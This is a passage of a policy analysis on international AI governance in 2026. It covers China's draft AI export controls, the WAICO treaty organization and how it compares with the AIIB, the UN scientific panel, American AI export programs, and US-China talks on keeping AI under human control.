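On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defense or core government work. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), it would also ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws.

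According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, but it would exempt models already released and automatically permit future open releases. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but would be exempt because it is already out. A successor of the same size would need permission, which Moonshot could expect to receive if it published the weights.

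Registration began the same day, before the rules were final. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires exporters of the listed technologies to report who will receive them, in which country and for what use. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state broadcaster's social media account quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

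As drafted, the controls would do little to stop free releases, which many scholars and companies in China want to continue. But the controls would let the government refuse a release, and it could later make permission less automatic.

The American order cut off remote use of a model, which the Chinese draft would still allow. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that access through websites, apps and paid connections would be exempt, while deploying a restricted model abroad would not. A government that insisted on running Chinese models itself would therefore be more exposed to Beijing's controls than one that used them remotely through a provider in Hangzhou.

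### What the adopters accepted and what they gained

None of the four governments is known to have adopted a Chinese safety test or threshold. Singapore chose its own tests and an American grader. American rules are the only foreign ones that visibly changed any of these governments' plans. Malaysia backed away from Huawei's chips and promised to respect export controls.

Singapore may be a poor guide to other countries because it has skilled testers and money. A small ministry that bought a complete system from Z.ai or Huawei, installed by Chinese engineers, might keep whatever settings and tests came with it. Wong and Fedasiuk's argument about convenience applies better to such a ministry than to one that downloads a model. The same would be true of a ministry that bought a complete American system.

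Governments have made only modest gains so far from playing suppliers against each other. Ethiopia's talks with Ericsson led ZTE to drop a demand for $150 million, but no AI buyer has reported a similar concession. A free model leaves little price to negotiate, so governments would have to bargain over cloud contracts, chips and engineers' time. After years of using American models, Singapore got Alibaba's help with training, which gave Alibaba a national program to advertise. Tanzania has kept its options open but is not known to have gained anything from it yet.

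Using more than one supplier also protects a government against the next order from Washington or Beijing. Sharma notes that Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases. In the invented example above, a second base would add $100,000 per service in training and testing costs to each upgrade. Singapore can afford that. A ministry with two engineers might do better to run one model, keep its own copy of the training data and decide in advance which model it would switch to.

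## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its rivals

Malaysia, Tanzania and Cameroon have all joined WAICO, China's new treaty organization, though none of them is known to have adopted a Chinese safety test. Free models have done little to spread Chinese rules abroad. WAICO could do more if its members ever negotiate rules.

### From a speech to a treaty

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that China (2025) later resubmitted to a UN commission. It calls for equal attention to development and security and supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN, whereas WAICO is outside the UN system.

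Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on July 26, 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference released a 13-point plan, which Xinhua published as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan would have countries write technical standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC, so China was not proposing to replace them. But Chinese officials said the organization would help countries align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

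Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, and by June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the treaty for China on July 16, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a group meeting in Beijing two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

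Signing a treaty usually signals an intention to join, and a government becomes bound when it ratifies or accepts the text. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify, that WAICO had 38 founding members, and that the organization was still being set up, Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports.

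On November 18, Russia's government accepted the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Russia's foreign ministry has to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the treaty's official records.

### What the organization may do

Under the treaty, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups, and any state may apply to join. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports these details and adds that the members had not yet settled the organization's leadership and governance.

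Much depends on how the Council votes and who pays. If each state has one vote and China pays most of the budget, China could lose a vote and still decide which projects get money. If the Council needs consensus, Brazil or Indonesia could block a text that is too similar to Chinese law, but Belarus could also block any text that covers surveillance.

Sources differ on whether standards are central to WAICO's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing technical standards first among the main functions, followed by interoperability and support for open source. SESEC says WAICO's priorities are building members' AI skills and access, matching suppliers with buyers, and helping the UN. Neither describes a power to impose a standard, inspect a developer or test a model.

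WAICO could still influence safety rules without such powers. World Trade Organization rules favor international standards and define an international body partly by whether every WTO member can join. Since any state may apply to WAICO, its members could argue that its standards qualify. Other governments would probably object, because WTO members have also agreed that international standards should be based on consensus and should not duplicate the work of bodies such as ISO.

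Mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's tests, is a simpler route. Suppose Indonesia and Pakistan each required a safety test before a hospital could use a chatbot, and WAICO's members agreed to accept each other's certificates. A Chinese developer could test its chatbot once in Shanghai and sell it in both countries. An American developer would have to test in each country separately or go to a laboratory in a member state. The Chinese test would gain influence without either country copying it.

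Guterres called for something similar in Shanghai, but for the whole world. He wanted mutually recognized standards for model testing, risk identification and liability, Caixin Global reports. Few of WAICO's members now require this kind of safety test, so they have little to recognize.

### What China has offered

The Chinese government, not WAICO, made the most concrete promises at the Shanghai conference. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. It will also set up cooperation centers with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, and install Mazu, an AI weather warning system, in 30 countries.

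The training program is small. Its 5,000 places over five years come to 1,000 a year, or about 27 a year for each member other than China if those members received them all. Huawei alone has promised to train sixty times as many people in Pakistan. The program could still matter if it trains the few officials who write a country's AI law, as the ITU's governance course tries to do, but it would matter much less if it trains programmers.

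Among the members, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted developing countries to have better access to advanced models and computing power. China can easily supply the models, since anyone can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, but computing power is harder to provide because China is short of advanced chips itself.

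Matchmaking may therefore be WAICO's most useful role, at least to Chinese companies. A ministry in Lusaka or Phnom Penh would describe what it needs, and the Secretariat would find a supplier, probably a Chinese one. As with ZTE in Ethiopia, the country might get a working system quickly without learning whether another supplier would have built it for less.

### How far the AIIB comparison holds

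China has founded a rival to Western-led international organizations before. Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013, when developing countries were complaining that they had too few votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The United States urged its allies to stay out. Twenty-one Asian governments signed a memorandum in Beijing a year later, none of them from the G7, the group of large rich democracies. In March 2015 Britain announced that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days.

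| | AIIB | WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From proposal to treaty | 20 months | 12 months |
| Founding members | 57 | 38 |
| G7 countries among them | 4 | 0 |
| What China put in | About $30 billion of $100 billion in capital | Headquarters; training and other aid pledged separately |
| China's formal power | About 26 percent of votes, enough to block major decisions | One of 38 members |

The comparison between the World AI Cooperation Organization and the AIIB holds for their origins. Both times, China answered a real complaint about representation, offered to host the new body and opened it to everyone. The new organization's lack of G7 members may not be permanent, since the AIIB had none at a similar age.

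European governments have less to gain from joining the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) than they had from joining the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). They joined the AIIB to have a say over its loans and to help their companies win contracts, and they would have had neither benefit as non-members. WAICO has nothing comparable to lend. A French developer can already sell its models in Senegal, and France can advise Senegal on AI law without joining WAICO. A Chinese official told Chatham House that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, but mostly with more developing countries.

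The AIIB's record also gives some reason to doubt that WAICO will export Chinese norms. The bank needed investors to buy its bonds and other development banks to share its early projects, and both expected familiar safeguards. So it adopted environmental and social rules much like the World Bank's and co-financed three of its first four projects with established lenders. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it suspended its business with Russia and Belarus, although China had not joined the sanctions. WAICO does not have to satisfy bond investors, so it is freer to write its own rules, but outsiders have less reason to follow them.

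### Who joined, and what for

SESEC lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It counts Russia as Asian. Five members belong to the G20: China, Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia did not join. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference, but Thailand is not on the list.

Skeptics can point out that no member except China produces a leading AI model, and SESEC notes that most have limited technical ability. Such members would struggle to correct a draft written in Shanghai, so a working group could endorse Chinese texts without being forced to. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or lead to de facto adoption of Chinese standards. By November, WAICO had produced no known guidelines, although Ma had said that drafting them would come first.

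*From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a Beijing university, argues that WAICO strengthens the representation of the Global South, meaning developing countries broadly. This is a fair point, since only one of the evaluation network's ten members is African and none is Latin American. Senegal and Brazil have no say when the network decides which languages to test or what counts as a harmful answer, though people there will use the models.

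Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the network, and it may show how most members see WAICO. It took part in the network's joint tests and then signed the treaty in Shanghai. Serbia joined while remaining tied to European AI standards. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI laws in late 2025 that sort systems by risk, as the European law does. These governments joined WAICO without exchanging one set of rules for another. Membership required little of them and might bring training, equipment or a chance to be heard.

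That makes the membership list poor evidence of Chinese influence. Better evidence would be a member rewriting its law to match a WAICO text, or refusing to adopt a Chinese proposal and getting it changed, but no member is known to have done either.

### The UN panel and dialogue

China says WAICO will support the UN, which has its own process on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and that July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

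In August 2025, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for two new bodies (Russian text, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025). The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. It summarizes the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year but may not recommend particular policies. The second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where governments discuss that evidence. Its first full session took place in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body covers military AI.

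By then the United States had turned against the process. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel still has two American members, because experts sit as individuals. It also has two Chinese members, including Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. China risked little by voting for the panel, since nothing the panel publishes can bind China either.

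The panel can affect safety norms by changing what governments believe. Climate policy has worked partly this way since the 1980s, when the UN created a panel to review the science. If 40 experts, including Chinese and American ones, agreed that a certain test predicts whether a model can help make a pathogen, a Chinese regulator could use the test without seeming to give in to Washington. But the AI panel depends on published evidence, and developers hold most of the evidence about the most advanced models.

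The UN can offer less practical help than China. Guterres said in Shanghai that more than 20 countries had joined a UN network for building AI skills, and that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development. He had earlier set a target of $3 billion, which would have to come from voluntary contributions.

### American packages and coalitions

Three days before Li proposed WAICO, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. It called for exporting the full set of American AI technology, including hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to countries willing to join an American alliance. The robotics researcher Liu proposed much the same strategy for China.

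An executive order signed the same day created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips to security measures, and the government helps them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the administration added a Tech Corps, which sends volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps to help countries use American AI.

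The United States also leads Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its founding declaration, and the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India joined soon afterward. None of these countries appears on SESEC's list of WAICO members. Pax Silica decides whom its members trust as suppliers, but it does not set safety tests. A country that values access to Nvidia chips may hesitate to build a public service on Huawei's, as Malaysia did.

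Buyers of an American package also get an American developer's refusals, usage rules and security settings. This is closer to exporting a safety norm than anything WAICO has done, but it lasts only as long as the customer keeps buying. Washington's June order on Claude Fable 5 showed buyers what they would be relying on.

### What Trump and Xi say they agreed

The United States rejects global AI bodies but talks to China about AI. In May 2024, officials from both countries met in Geneva to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing.

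After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November, and three accounts of that conversation followed:

- Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without saying what these would be.
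- China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke quotes both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front*.
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

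These accounts don't contradict one another, because the Chinese phrase is broad enough to include Bessent's claim. But the phrase may mean something different in China, where Chatham House argues that human control effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. An American general would more likely take it to mean that a soldier can stop a weapon.

Even Bessent's version leaves open the main question of how closely a person must be involved in a military decision. A person is involved if an officer approves each target, which would change how armies fight, but also if an officer switches on a system in the morning that picks its own targets until evening, which might not change anything.

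### Would a deal matter more than a committee?

The American and Chinese governments would probably have more influence than standards bodies over norms for the most dangerous AI abilities. Companies in the two countries build nearly all of the strongest models, and both governments have moved this year to control access to them. A vote in SC 42 or the ITU could not stop Moonshot from posting its next model.

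A deal between the two governments might give defenders more time to prepare for AI hacking, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. The governments could agree that no developer would publish the weights of a model with a given hacking ability until a year after the first model reached it. Defenders would then have twelve months to fix flaws before attackers could download such a model, about twice as long as they have now. They would have less time only if a developer in a third country, such as Mistral in France, published such a model sooner, or if somebody stole the weights.

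Each side could also check, at least partly, whether the other was keeping its promise, because a company can't secretly publish a model for the whole world. Neither side could check limits on what companies do inside their laboratories, or human control over weapons, in the same way. Two identical drones can run different software, so satellite images can't show which one waits for an officer's approval.

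But the deal would need a way of measuring hacking ability that both sides accept. The same model can pass or fail the same test depending on how evaluators count repeated attempts. Disagreements like that can hold up a treaty for years. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each estimated the size of the other's explosions from the shaking of the ground, which varies with the local rock, and Washington accused Moscow of cheating. The treaty took effect only in December 1990, after scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site and the governments agreed on methods.

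AI testers could settle some of this in advance, without a summit. Chinese researchers can already download the evaluation network's guide. If diplomats ever ask for a common test, they will probably take one that testers in both countries already use. Committees and institutes would then supply the test, and the two governments would set the limit and provide the means to enforce it.

A deal would not address most of the problems that safety rules cover. Hiring software that marks down mothers, or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Yoruba, doesn't threaten either government enough for presidents to discuss it. National laws, European standards and ISO's guides would still govern those cases.

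China's promises to WAICO members make it harder to limit releases. Xi told them to encourage open source, and Hun Manet asked for more access to advanced models. Under the one-year rule, Cambodia would get the strongest models later than it does now, while American and Chinese companies went on using theirs, and it would have had no part in the decision. Beijing would have to explain that to the governments it has just invited to help write the rules, and some of them might regret joining.
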